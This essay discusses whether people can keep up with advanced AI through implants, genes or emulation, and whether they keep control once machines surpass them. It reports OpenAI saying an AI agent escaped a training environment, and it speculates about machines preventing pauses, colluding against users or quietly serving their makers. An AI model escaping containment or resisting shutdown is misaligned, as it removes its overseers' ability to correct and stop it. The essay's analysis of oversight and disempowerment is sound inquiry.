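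Learning to navigate can change the brain. Woollett and Maguire (2011) scanned trainee London taxi drivers before and after they spent years memorising the city's streets. Part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory and finding one's way, had grown in those who qualified, but not in those who failed or in people who never trained. The evidence that satellite navigation has the opposite effect is much weaker. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 drivers and found that those who relied on it more had worse spatial memory. When they retested 13 of the drivers three years later, the heavier users had declined more. Thirteen people are far too few to be sure of this, and people whose sense of direction is getting worse may start using satellite navigation more.

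### When AI teaches

AI can also give people more practice. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help while they practised mathematics. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those with an ordinary one solved 48% more of the practice problems but did 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm, but it did not improve students' exam results, although it more than doubled their practice scores.

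Three randomised trials reported in 2026 also point in different directions:

| Trial | Who used the tutor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Students in Sierra Leone, led by teachers for eight weeks | Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Students in 18 Tennessee middle schools | Small gains, similar to those from the same software without AI |
| Liu and colleagues | Students of 30 instructors at a US university | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

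If scores follow a bell curve, the gain in Sierra Leone would move an average student up to about the 60th percentile, and the loss at the university would move an average student down to about the 36th. The Sierra Leone gain equaled more than a year of typical progress, and the strongest students gained most. Students in Tennessee seldom used the tutor, so that trial shows little about the effects of using it.

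The trials differ in the students' ages, the subjects and what the students would have had instead, so they don't show why the results differ. Supervision is a plausible reason, because a teacher can make sure that students try a problem before they see the answer, whereas a university student with a deadline has a strong incentive to skip that step. The results suggest that AI doesn't inevitably make people worse at thinking, but also that access to a good tutor isn't enough.

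### Go players got better

Go, a board game far harder for computers than chess, is the clearest case of people improving after a machine overtook them. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), by Shin and colleagues, used a strong Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Move quality had been fairly level for decades, then rose clearly after machines became better than people. Players also tried more new moves, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves.

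Nobody can be certain that AI caused all of this, because every professional got access to strong programs at about the same time. But the timing fits, and players study with these programs. Go also gives people unusually good reasons to keep their skills. Professionals have to play without help in tournaments, and the audience comes to watch people play. A programmer whose employer allows AI all day never faces such a test. Even in Go, the incentive has limits. Lee retired in 2019, citing machines that he could never beat.

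### The first fish in the cave

The first fish to enter dark caves had working eyes. Their eyes became useless immediately but shrank only many generations later. The comparison with human thinking works best at the early stage, when the eyes were useless but still intact. People who once calculated for a living lost their jobs even though they could still do arithmetic as well as before. If machines take over most mental work, human minds could likewise lose much of their use without losing any ability.

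The comparison fails at the next stage, because people don't inherit their parents' lack of practice the way the fish inherited damaged genes. A child whose parents can't find their way without a phone is born as able to learn to read a map as any other child. People can also practise a skill that is no longer useful, as chess and Go players do, whereas the fish couldn't bring back the light.

A society can still lose a skill without any genetic change. A doctor who learned to read scans without AI can probably relearn it, but one who trained with AI from the first day would be learning it for the first time. If hospitals and firms give beginners' work to machines, the last people who can do it unaided will eventually retire, and anyone who wants to learn it after that will have to use records or the machines.

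## Can people keep pace by augmenting their brains?

Kurzweil and Elon Musk agree that machines will far surpass the brains people are born with, but they think people can keep up by merging with the machines. In 2024 Kurzweil expected that during the 2030s people would connect the upper layers of their neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. He expected this to make AI an extension of people rather than a competitor. Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, said at its 2019 launch event that even a benign AI would leave people behind, but that a fast enough connection between their brains and machines would let them "go along for the ride".

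Brain implants are the most direct way to try to keep pace with machines. People could also take drugs, choose or edit their children's genes, or copy a brain into a computer.

### Reading intentions from the brain

Casey Harrell has ALS, a disease that cuts the brain off from the muscles, and he can no longer speak clearly or use his hands. Surgeons put 256 electrodes into the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to say a word, neurons there still fire in a distinctive pattern. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark et al., 2026) explains how a computer turns this activity into text. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is attempting, and a language model then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

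Harrell used the brain-computer interface at home for more than 3,800 hours in nearly two years and produced almost two million words. He rated 53% of the sentences as completely right without correction, corrected another 13%, and judged 26% mostly right. *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, by Harrell and Card, describes days of email, video meetings and games with his daughter. Harrell writes that he can do everything a normal computer user does, "just slower".

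Other volunteers type by attempting finger movements. One of them reached 22 words a minute, according to Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people*. The review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives the record for decoded speech as 78 words a minute, with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words. At five characters a word and one bit a character, the speeds compare like this:

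| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant, attempted finger movements | 22 | 1.8 |
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | 3.0 |
| Harrell's implant, everyday use | 56 | 4.7 |
| Record for decoded speech | 78 | 6.5 |
| Fast typist | 120 | 10 |
| Conversation | 160 | 13.3 |

Neuralink's participants mostly control a cursor, and the company measures their speed by how quickly they click on squares in a grid. On a grid of 1,024 (2¹⁰) squares, each correct click conveys 10 bits, so one correct click a second is 10 bits per second. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which relays the company's figures, puts able-bodied people with a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second. ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a table kept by fans, lists personal records for six participants, ranging from 4.9 to 10.4. The best users match able-bodied people using a mouse. That is an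 enormous gain for a paralysed person, but an able-bodied person would gain little or no speed from the brain surgery.

The number of Neuralink users is growing, though much more slowly than the company planned. According to ElonX, Neuralink once showed investors plans that added up to 117 people with implants by the end of 2026, but it had reached 19 by the end of 2025. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the total had passed 30 by late November 2026. US regulators had just let the company start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device.

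Its competitors have made different compromises. Synchron threads its electrodes through a vein, which avoids opening the skull but puts them further from the neurons, so they pick up much less detail. It had put implants in ten people by 2025. Paradromics began human trials in 2026 and announced in September that its first participant, a Michigan woman with motor neurone disease, had used the implant to talk to her grandchildren on the phone. The following month it got permission to recruit from anywhere in the United States.

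Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a rate of more than 200 bits per second, which would be twenty times faster than any typist. But the company got that figure by playing tones to sheep and working out from their brain activity which tones they had heard. This shows that the device can carry a lot of information, but not that a person can produce intentions at 200 bits per second. If human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, a faster connection to the brain won't raise that rate.

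### Why writing in is harder

Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, moves a cursor using threads implanted in his motor cortex. The threads only read signals, so an AI's output still reaches him through his eyes and ears. LIFE magazine's profile of him nonetheless presents him as the start of a merger between humans and AI. Vance writes in *The Merge* that while others talk to AI through chat windows, Arbaugh would have it "fused right into his brain".

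Reading information from the brain is easier than writing information into it because researchers can train a decoder on known answers. They ask a volunteer to try to say a sentence they have chosen, and adjust the decoder until its output matches. The decoder can also infer words from a noisy signal, since most strings of sounds aren't English.

Putting knowledge into a brain would mean changing the connections between its cells. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil himself pointed out that if he learned French, he couldn't download it to a reader, because the learning consists of intricate patterns of these connections. Every brain also stores French in its own way, so an engineer would have to find out which connections to change in each person. An electrode can only pass current, which sets off whatever cells are nearby.

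Devices that do send signals into the nervous system get around this problem. A cochlear implant can restore hearing with about twenty electrodes because the inner ear is laid out by pitch, like a piano keyboard. Stimulators for Parkinson's disease only have to interrupt a faulty rhythm. Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* describes a stroke patient with a single implant, made by Cortec, that let the patient control a computer and also stimulated the brain to help recovery, though the stimulation carried no information. Cortec's chief executive believes this is the first case of one implant doing both.

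In one encouraging experiment on memory from 2018, Robert Hampson, Theodore Berger and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus while epilepsy patients successfully memorised pictures. They then stimulated the same region with patterns modelled on those recordings, and the patients' memory improved by about a third. This suggests that implants could strengthen the brain's own process for storing memories, though supplying a memory the patient never formed would be far harder. Kurzweil predicted in a 2008 article that implants would improve people's senses, memory and thinking in the 2020s, but so far they have mainly restored abilities lost to illness or injury.

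Each electrode thread pushed into the cortex also displaces tissue, so surgeons can't simply keep adding more, as Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) points out. The patent describes a way around this, in which neurons grown outside the body sit on the surface of the cortex and send their own fibres into it. A camera or electrodes would record the cells' activity, and light would send signals to them. The idea is clever because living cells make connections that no surgeon could, but a patent doesn't show that it works.

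### Drugs and genes

Of the ways to augment the brain, drugs help the least. Roberts and colleagues pooled trials in healthy adults in 2020 and found average improvements of 0.21 standard deviations from methylphenidate (Ritalin) and 0.12 from modafinil, which would be about two or three points on an IQ scale. These drugs mostly help people stay alert and on task, so there is little reason to expect much more from higher doses.

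Genes have more potential. A couple using IVF could test several embryos and implant the one with the highest genetic score for intelligence. The average gain is

15 × √(R²/2) × m,

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, R² is the share of people's differences in IQ that the score explains, and m is how many standard deviations the best of n embryos stands above the average one. Dividing by two allows for the fact that siblings differ less than strangers do. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published a table of such gains in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). Their figures correspond to R² = 0.5, a nearly perfect score. The last column below uses 0.05, which is closer to what scores could do a few years later:

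| Embryos to choose from | Gain in Shulman and Bostrom's table | Gain if the score explains 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 7.7 points |

Karavani and colleagues tested embryo selection with real genetic scores in 2019 and found a gain of only about 2.5 IQ points. A score's overall accuracy can overstate its usefulness here, because part of it comes from differences between families, which don't help in choosing between siblings. Better data should raise the gain. In 2024 The Guardian reported that the American company Heliospect Genomics was already telling customers to expect more than six points.

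A small rise in average IQ can noticeably increase the share of people with very high IQs. If every child gained 11.5 points, the share with an IQ above 145 would rise from about one in 740 to one in 78. If every child gained 2.5 points, it would rise only to about one in 430.

The physicist Stephen Hsu thinks the eventual limit is far higher. In Nautilus' *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, he argues that thousands of genetic variants each have a small effect on intelligence, and that editing all of them to the better version would raise it by roughly 100 standard deviations, to an IQ of over 1,000. A simple model that gives a similar number assumes N variants with equal effects, with each version equally common. The average person then has half of the good copies, and the perfect genome is √(2N) standard deviations above average, which is 100 when N = 5,000.

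The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that effects measured among ordinary people keep adding up far outside the observed range. An IQ of 200 should occur in only about one person in 76 billion, so nobody knows what 1,000 would mean, or whether such a brain would be healthy. Shulman and Bostrom were more cautious and put the limit between 100 and 300 points, which would still produce people much more intelligent than anyone in history.

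Time is a much bigger obstacle than the biological limit. A child conceived in 2027 would be 25 in about 2053, and at the present pace chips would improve many thousandfold by then. Shulman and Bostrom describe a way to save some time by turning embryos' cells into eggs and sperm and breeding several generations in a laboratory dish, though the last generation would still have to grow up. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos could add up to 65 IQ points. Researchers have made working eggs from stem cells in mice.

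Hsu answered the objection about speed by arguing that AI might be harder than people assume, since nobody knew how to find the few programs that think among all possible ones. In that case, it would take smarter people to build smarter machines, which would then help improve people's DNA. That was a reasonable position when experts expected human-level AI around 2050. It is much weaker now that ordinary researchers have built machines that prove theorems the researchers couldn't prove themselves. Hsu also wrote that enhanced humans would be "perhaps eventually surpassed", so even by his account, genetic enhancement may only delay the point at which machines overtake people.

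### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would avoid the slowness of biology by running a working model of a brain on a computer. This would require scanning a brain in enough detail to model every neuron and connection. In Scientific American, Kurzweil suggested starting with a brain frozen just before the person's death and examining it one very thin slice at a time.

Scanning has made the most progress. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A map of a male fly's whole central nervous system followed in 2025. That same year, the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, or around one five-hundredth of its brain. That map covers about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections.

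A human brain has over 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Google and Harvard researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to store their map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that rate, a brain of 1.3 million cubic millimetres would take

1.3 × 10⁶ × 1.4 petabytes ≈ 1.8 million petabytes.

Kurzweil expected detailed maps of the human brain by the third decade of this century, which now looks very unlikely.

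Modelling a brain is harder than scanning it, because a map shows which cells connect but not how strongly, or how the connections change as the animal learns. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986 and still can't reproduce all of its behaviour. Modelling the fly has been more successful in some respects. A simple simulation built from the FlyWire map correctly predicted which neurons make the fly extend its mouthparts when it tastes sugar. The result is impressive, but it concerns a reflex, and a person who wants to survive as software also needs their memories preserved.

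Running the model could take between one and a million H100s, depending on how much biological detail it needs. A working emulation would have the same advantages over a brain as other software. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumed that emulations would arrive before human-level AI, in which case copied people might dominate the economy. Human-level AI now looks likely to arrive first. An emulated mathematician would then enter a world full of AI mathematicians, with a mind that evolved for other purposes.

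### The slowest part of a merged mind

Suppose surgeons could solve all the problems with implants. A merged mind would still contain a biological brain working at its old speed, and that limits how fast the whole can go. If a share b of the steps in a task must pass through the brain, and the machine does the rest k times faster than before, the whole task goes faster by a factor of

1 / (b + (1 − b)/k).

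Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. When b is a tenth, the result can never exceed 10, however large k becomes:

| Share done by the brain | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 1,000 times faster | Rest instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

Working on several tasks at once doesn't remove the limit. If each task needs a tenth of the thinking time it used to, one person can finish at most ten times as many. A person who did an hour-long job a million times faster could spend only 3.6 milliseconds thinking about it, less than the 5 milliseconds between spikes of a neuron firing 200 times a second.

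The calculation covers only speed, not the quality of answers. A merged mind that took as long as a person to think could still reach much better answers. But it would have to compete with machines that reach equally good answers faster because they don't depend on a brain.

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that implants would do little to relieve this bottleneck. People can already get information from a computer by looking at a screen, and the eye delivers data far faster than the brain can make sense of it. Suppose an hour of work with an AI consists of 6 minutes of typing, 24 minutes of reading and thinking, and 30 minutes of waiting for the machine. An implant that made typing instantaneous would save 6 minutes, making the work 11% faster. An instantaneous AI would save another 30 minutes, but the person would still need 24 minutes to read and think, which a faster connection would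 not shorten. Because the gain from an implant is small and brain surgery risks infection and bleeding, a healthy person has good reason to keep using a keyboard.

Kurzweil replies that he wants to add layers to the neocortex, and these layers would take part in the thinking instead of delivering finished answers to it. The structure of the brain gives this idea some support. Its two halves can each perceive and learn, but they work as one mind because about 200 million nerve fibres join them. A connection that wide between a brain and a computer might join them just as closely.

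Neuralink's implant has about 1,000 electrodes, so it would need to become 200,000 times wider. Stevenson and Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled every 7.4 years since the 1950s. At that pace, the widening would take

7.4 × log₂ 200,000 ≈ 130 years.

Engineers could speed this up greatly, especially with AI's help, and grafted neurons might make the old trend irrelevant. But Kurzweil predicts that the neocortex will be connected to the cloud in the 2030s, and that connection would have to write to the brain as well as read from it. Bostrom's objection is therefore convincing for any implant that exists or is in trials, but less so for the device Kurzweil imagines, which nobody knows how to build.

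### Enhanced or marginal?

Kurzweil's reply has the awkward consequence that the biological brain would do little of the thinking once the new layers are added. He expects the artificial parts of people's minds to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological parts soon after the two are connected, and millions of times by 2045. At a thousand to one, the brain would supply 0.1% of the merged mind's capacity, and at a million to one, 0.0001%.

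On one reading, a person who adds layers of artificial cortex has grown. Nobody measures how much of a person is present by counting operations. The cerebellum holds about 80% of the brain's neurons, yet people who lose it to disease keep their memories and most of their personality, so a small share of the neurons can matter most to who someone is. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a notebook can be part of someone's mind if it does the job of memory, as it does for Otto, an imagined man with Alzheimer's disease. If a notebook can be part of the mind, artificial cortex surely can be too.

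On the other reading, the biological brain no longer contributes to the merged mind's work. In principle, one could test this by switching off each part in turn. If the merged mind works just as well without the brain, the brain's marginal contribution is zero, even if the person feels otherwise. If the brain slows the work down, its contribution is negative, and a company would have a reason to leave it out. Owning a very capable assistant doesn't make someone capable, and it is hard to say why putting the assistant inside the skull should change that.

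The test can't show whether the person survives. In Scientific American, Kurzweil imagines scanning himself and starting the copy. It remembers growing up in Queens and is delighted that the technology works, but "old Ray" is still in his original brain. If survival requires only that memories and character continue, the original and the copy have equal claims to be Kurzweil, but if it requires the same living brain, the copy is a new person who is mistaken about his past.

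Replacing a brain gradually, as in Moravec's story of the surgeon, never produces two people who each claim to be the original, and Chalmers thinks this makes it the safer way to become software. The philosopher Susan Schneider is unconvinced and has warned that merging with AI could amount to suicide for the human mind. No experiment could show who is right, because the resulting mind would claim to be the same person either way.

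Kurzweil asks how a human brain enhanced a millionfold would differ from an artificial mind copied from a human brain and then expanded by the same factor. If there is no difference, as he seems to think, a successful merger with machines would preserve something that came from people, but the biological brain would do hardly any of the thinking. People without the enhancement would be no better off than if the machines had no human origins. Hsu expects them to stop understanding what is going on around them and to treat machine intelligence as everyday magic.

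## If people are less capable than machines, do they still decide, and do they still matter?

People who can't follow what machines are doing might still be in charge of them. Shareholders direct managers who know far more about the business than they do, and a patient can refuse an operation that every surgeon in the hospital recommends. Shareholders have this authority because they own the company, and patients because the law lets them decide about their own bodies. Ability doesn't determine how much someone matters either. A person with advanced dementia has the same right as a professor not to be harmed. So falling behind machines would not by itself take away people's right to decide or their moral importance.

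People could still lose the power to decide. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, the effective control over it. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the relevant information. Louis XIV became king of France at four, but his mother and Cardinal Mazarin governed. He took over after he grew up, but people who fall far behind machines have no such prospect.

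### Why patients can direct surgeons

People can control experts who know more than they do if they can dismiss them, consult a rival and see how the advice turns out.

People can dismiss an expert without being experts themselves, but only if they can enforce the decision and manage tolerably well without the expert. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A country that ran its hospitals and power grid on AI would lose far more from a pause, and a machine much more capable than its owners might find ways to prevent one.

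A patient who knows no medicine can ask two surgeons for advice and have each comment on the other's. People could check machines far more capable than themselves in the same way, as long as the machines don't make the same errors or cooperate against the user. Today's models often fail on the same questions, which suggests that the first condition may be hard to meet. Competition can weaken human control, since a company that rarely checks its AI's decisions can move faster than one that always does.

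As for results, Aristotle pointed out in the *Politics* that a guest judges a dinner better than the cook does. People can likewise tell whether they are in pain or out of work, however clever the machine that advised them. But this works poorly when results are slow or decisions are rare. Suppose a loyal adviser gives good advice 99% of the time, and one that quietly favours its maker does so 98% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, someone would have to check about

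7.84 × (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.02) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

decisions by each adviser, where 7.84 is the constant for those error rates. A government decides whether to go to war only a few times in a generation.

People's judgment of results therefore suffers most from a very large gap in ability, and the other safeguards depend on that judgment. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad has no reason to dismiss an adviser and little basis for choosing between two. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years people will "have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science.

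### Kurzweil's servants

In 2001, Kurzweil predicted "transcendent servants" that would need only a trivial part of their intelligence to look after what he called a "revered biological legacy". If, as he assumed, machine intelligence becomes a trillion trillion (10²⁴) times as powerful as all human intelligence, giving every person the help of a million human minds would use a billionth of a billionth of it (10⁶/10²⁴).

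But something can take few resources and still not get done. Protecting the forests where orangutans live would cost a tiny share of world output, yet people still clear them for palm oil. Kurzweil's scenario depends on machines revering people, and his main reason for expecting this is that machine intelligence will derive from human designs, so civilisation will remain human. Being derived from human designs is a weak guarantee that machines will revere people, since children don't always look after their parents.

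Even if the machines are kind, people in this future don't decide much. The same essay predicts that progress will "literally get out of our control" and that people will lose the illusion that they can switch the machines off. Elon Musk similarly expects superintelligent AI to leave people "like pet Labradors", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Like pets, people could still matter a great deal to the machines without having any say in important decisions.

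### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions have never served people's interests mainly out of goodwill. People influence the economy, culture and the state deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because these systems depend on their work and thinking. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If machines replace that work and thinking, people lose this influence, even if no machine rebels or seeks power.

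People can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customers earn wages too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. If AI does the work, workers no longer receive most of the income, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers want. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. Students and employers also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes replacement more likely.

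People might still be richer than ever for a while, living on dividends or government payments while directing an ever smaller share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

Ideas have so far needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on most ideas, a harmful one could thrive without human believers. AI could also test many versions of a message and find the ones that people resist least. This weakens Aristotle's point that a dinner guest judges a meal better than the cook, because an AI that can change people's preferences no longer has to satisfy the ones they already have.

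Governments have needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend the vote. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and used machines in its offices and army would lose those reasons. The three systems also affect each other. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits influencing voters and laws, which makes it harder for the state to protect people's place in the economy.

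Oil states provide a rough test of the argument about governments. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait have long relied more on oil revenue than on taxing their citizens, and neither is a democracy. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government stops depending on taxpayers. However, even oil states need people to work as police officers, soldiers and clerks, so none has been as independent of its population as a state run by machines would be.

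### Would people let it happen?

Retired people are a good counterexample to the claim that institutions serve only the people they need. Most no longer work, yet rich democracies spend a large share of their budgets on them, partly because they vote. But workers also have reasons to support pensions, since pensioners are their parents and grandparents and nearly every worker expects to grow old. Those reasons would not apply to machines if they did the work and everyone needed a pension.

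Another objection is that people will fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse and describe a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He points out that beliefs can change events. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of advanced AI could similarly cause political upheaval before the AI exists, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". There are already signs of opposition, such as a 2026 survey, mentioned by Castro, in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community.

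Jedlička is probably right that the change won't be smooth. But strikes, boycotts and tax revolts work because employers and governments need people's labour and money, so these tactics would lose their force as machines replaced people. His objection is therefore a better reason to act early than to expect a good outcome.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objects that human disempowerment is not happening as fast as predicted. In a Harvard lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people who believe in it would probably have predicted far more unemployment if they had been told five or ten years ago what AI can do today. This is a fair point about speed but weaker evidence about the eventual outcome, because institutions will keep needing people until machines can do nearly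 everything, and wages may even rise before they collapse. Ball also said that autonomous AI companies beating human competitors would be evidence against his view.

### The argument of November 2026

In November, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. On 22 November, two days after the release of the Riemann proof, Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Wang also found it hard to imagine people controlling a machine 1,000 times as capable as they are in every field. Together, these statements imply that companies shouldn't build such a machine.

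Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier in the month, according to Castro. He said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future is "a terrible sales pitch".

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November 2026), Mills reported that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. They argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, which they say people should use once the statistics show they are safer. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want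 to turn decisions over to AI. Amodei has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used. Amodei compared it to autocracy, which he thinks efficiency can't justify. He had "mixed" views on letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

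The comparison with cars has two weaknesses. A car's passenger still chooses the destination, whereas an AI that sets a country's priorities would be choosing the goals itself. Its failures would also be harder to count than crashes, because people disagree about what would count as a failure.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is sensible, but it may do little to keep people in control. Suppose AI systems draft a government's budget, assess its benefit claims and decide which companies to inspect. Each is a task, and ministers still sign the results, but together these tasks make up much of governing. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power in this way without anyone deciding to hand it over.

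On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They argued that even if an AI is perfectly aligned with what people want, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The proposal does not set the first limit. Constantin notes that it also leaves out who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

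OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity is convenient for comparing models with each other but poor for comparing them with people, because even quite old models predict text better than people do.

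Amodei also called for a "speed limit" that day and described two modest but concrete commitments. He said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

Some people openly favour a full handover to AI. The blogger Scott Alexander has written that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would let it choose humanity's direction. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would have consented. The first question is especially hard because people would have to judge the AI correctly before giving up the power to dismiss it.

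Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI leaders know a handover is unpopular but have no better plan. He thinks every alternative he knows of is unstable or worse, except not building superintelligent AI. The November statements mostly support him. Altman, Amodei and Wang agree that people should stay in charge, but none has explained how people could supervise a machine whose decisions they can't evaluate.

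### What keeps its point when a machine does it better?

People could be safe and comfortable and still be worse than machines at everything useful. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher accepts that people will become obsolete in most work and argues that this could be good for them. He prefers a "Virtual Utopia", where people give up on being useful and devote themselves to games and other low-stakes pursuits, to a "Cyborg Utopia", where they merge with technology to stay useful.

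Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a harder case, in which technology makes much of leisure unnecessary too. People no longer need to exercise if a pill keeps them fit, or to shop for presents if a machine chooses better ones. He thinks life could still contain pleasure, rich experiences, activities done for their own sake, and purposes that come from traditions or from other people.

People still play chess even though machines play it better. Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, 25 years after Deep Blue's victory. The philosopher Bernard Suits offered a reason that people play games in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer who only wanted the ball in the hole could carry it there. Similarly, a chess player who lets a program choose the moves gets better moves but is no longer doing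 what they set out to do.

But most people who play chess also have jobs, families and other ways of being useful, so its popularity doesn't show that games could fill a whole life.

Some games are also more vulnerable to machines than chess is. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) describes a friend who set a record for a tool-assisted speedrun of the video game Pokémon Blue after prompting Claude for a couple of days, despite never having run the game before. In these speedruns, people use software to work out the fastest possible sequence of button presses. A machine can take over the search that people enjoyed. It can't do that in speedruns where a person has to press the buttons live.

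Activities that people do mainly for the result lose the most purpose when machines can do them better. A researcher looking for a cancer drug should be glad if a machine finds it first, but her own search then loses most of its point. A father still has a reason to read a bedtime story even though a machine might read it better, because his child wants him to be the one reading.

Learning is valuable for what it produces, and the philosopher Sasha Mudd argues in Prospect that people also value it apart from that, because working things out for oneself develops curiosity, tolerance of uncertainty and independent judgment. That gives people a reason to learn mathematics that machines can already do, though Mudd fears that quick answers will tempt them not to bother.

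Making one's own decisions can be valuable in the same way. A machine might pick a better career for someone than they would, but they could still reasonably want to choose for themselves, because it is their life. Wanting to choose is a much weaker reason for a minister to reject a machine's better plan for flood defences, because other people could drown as a result.
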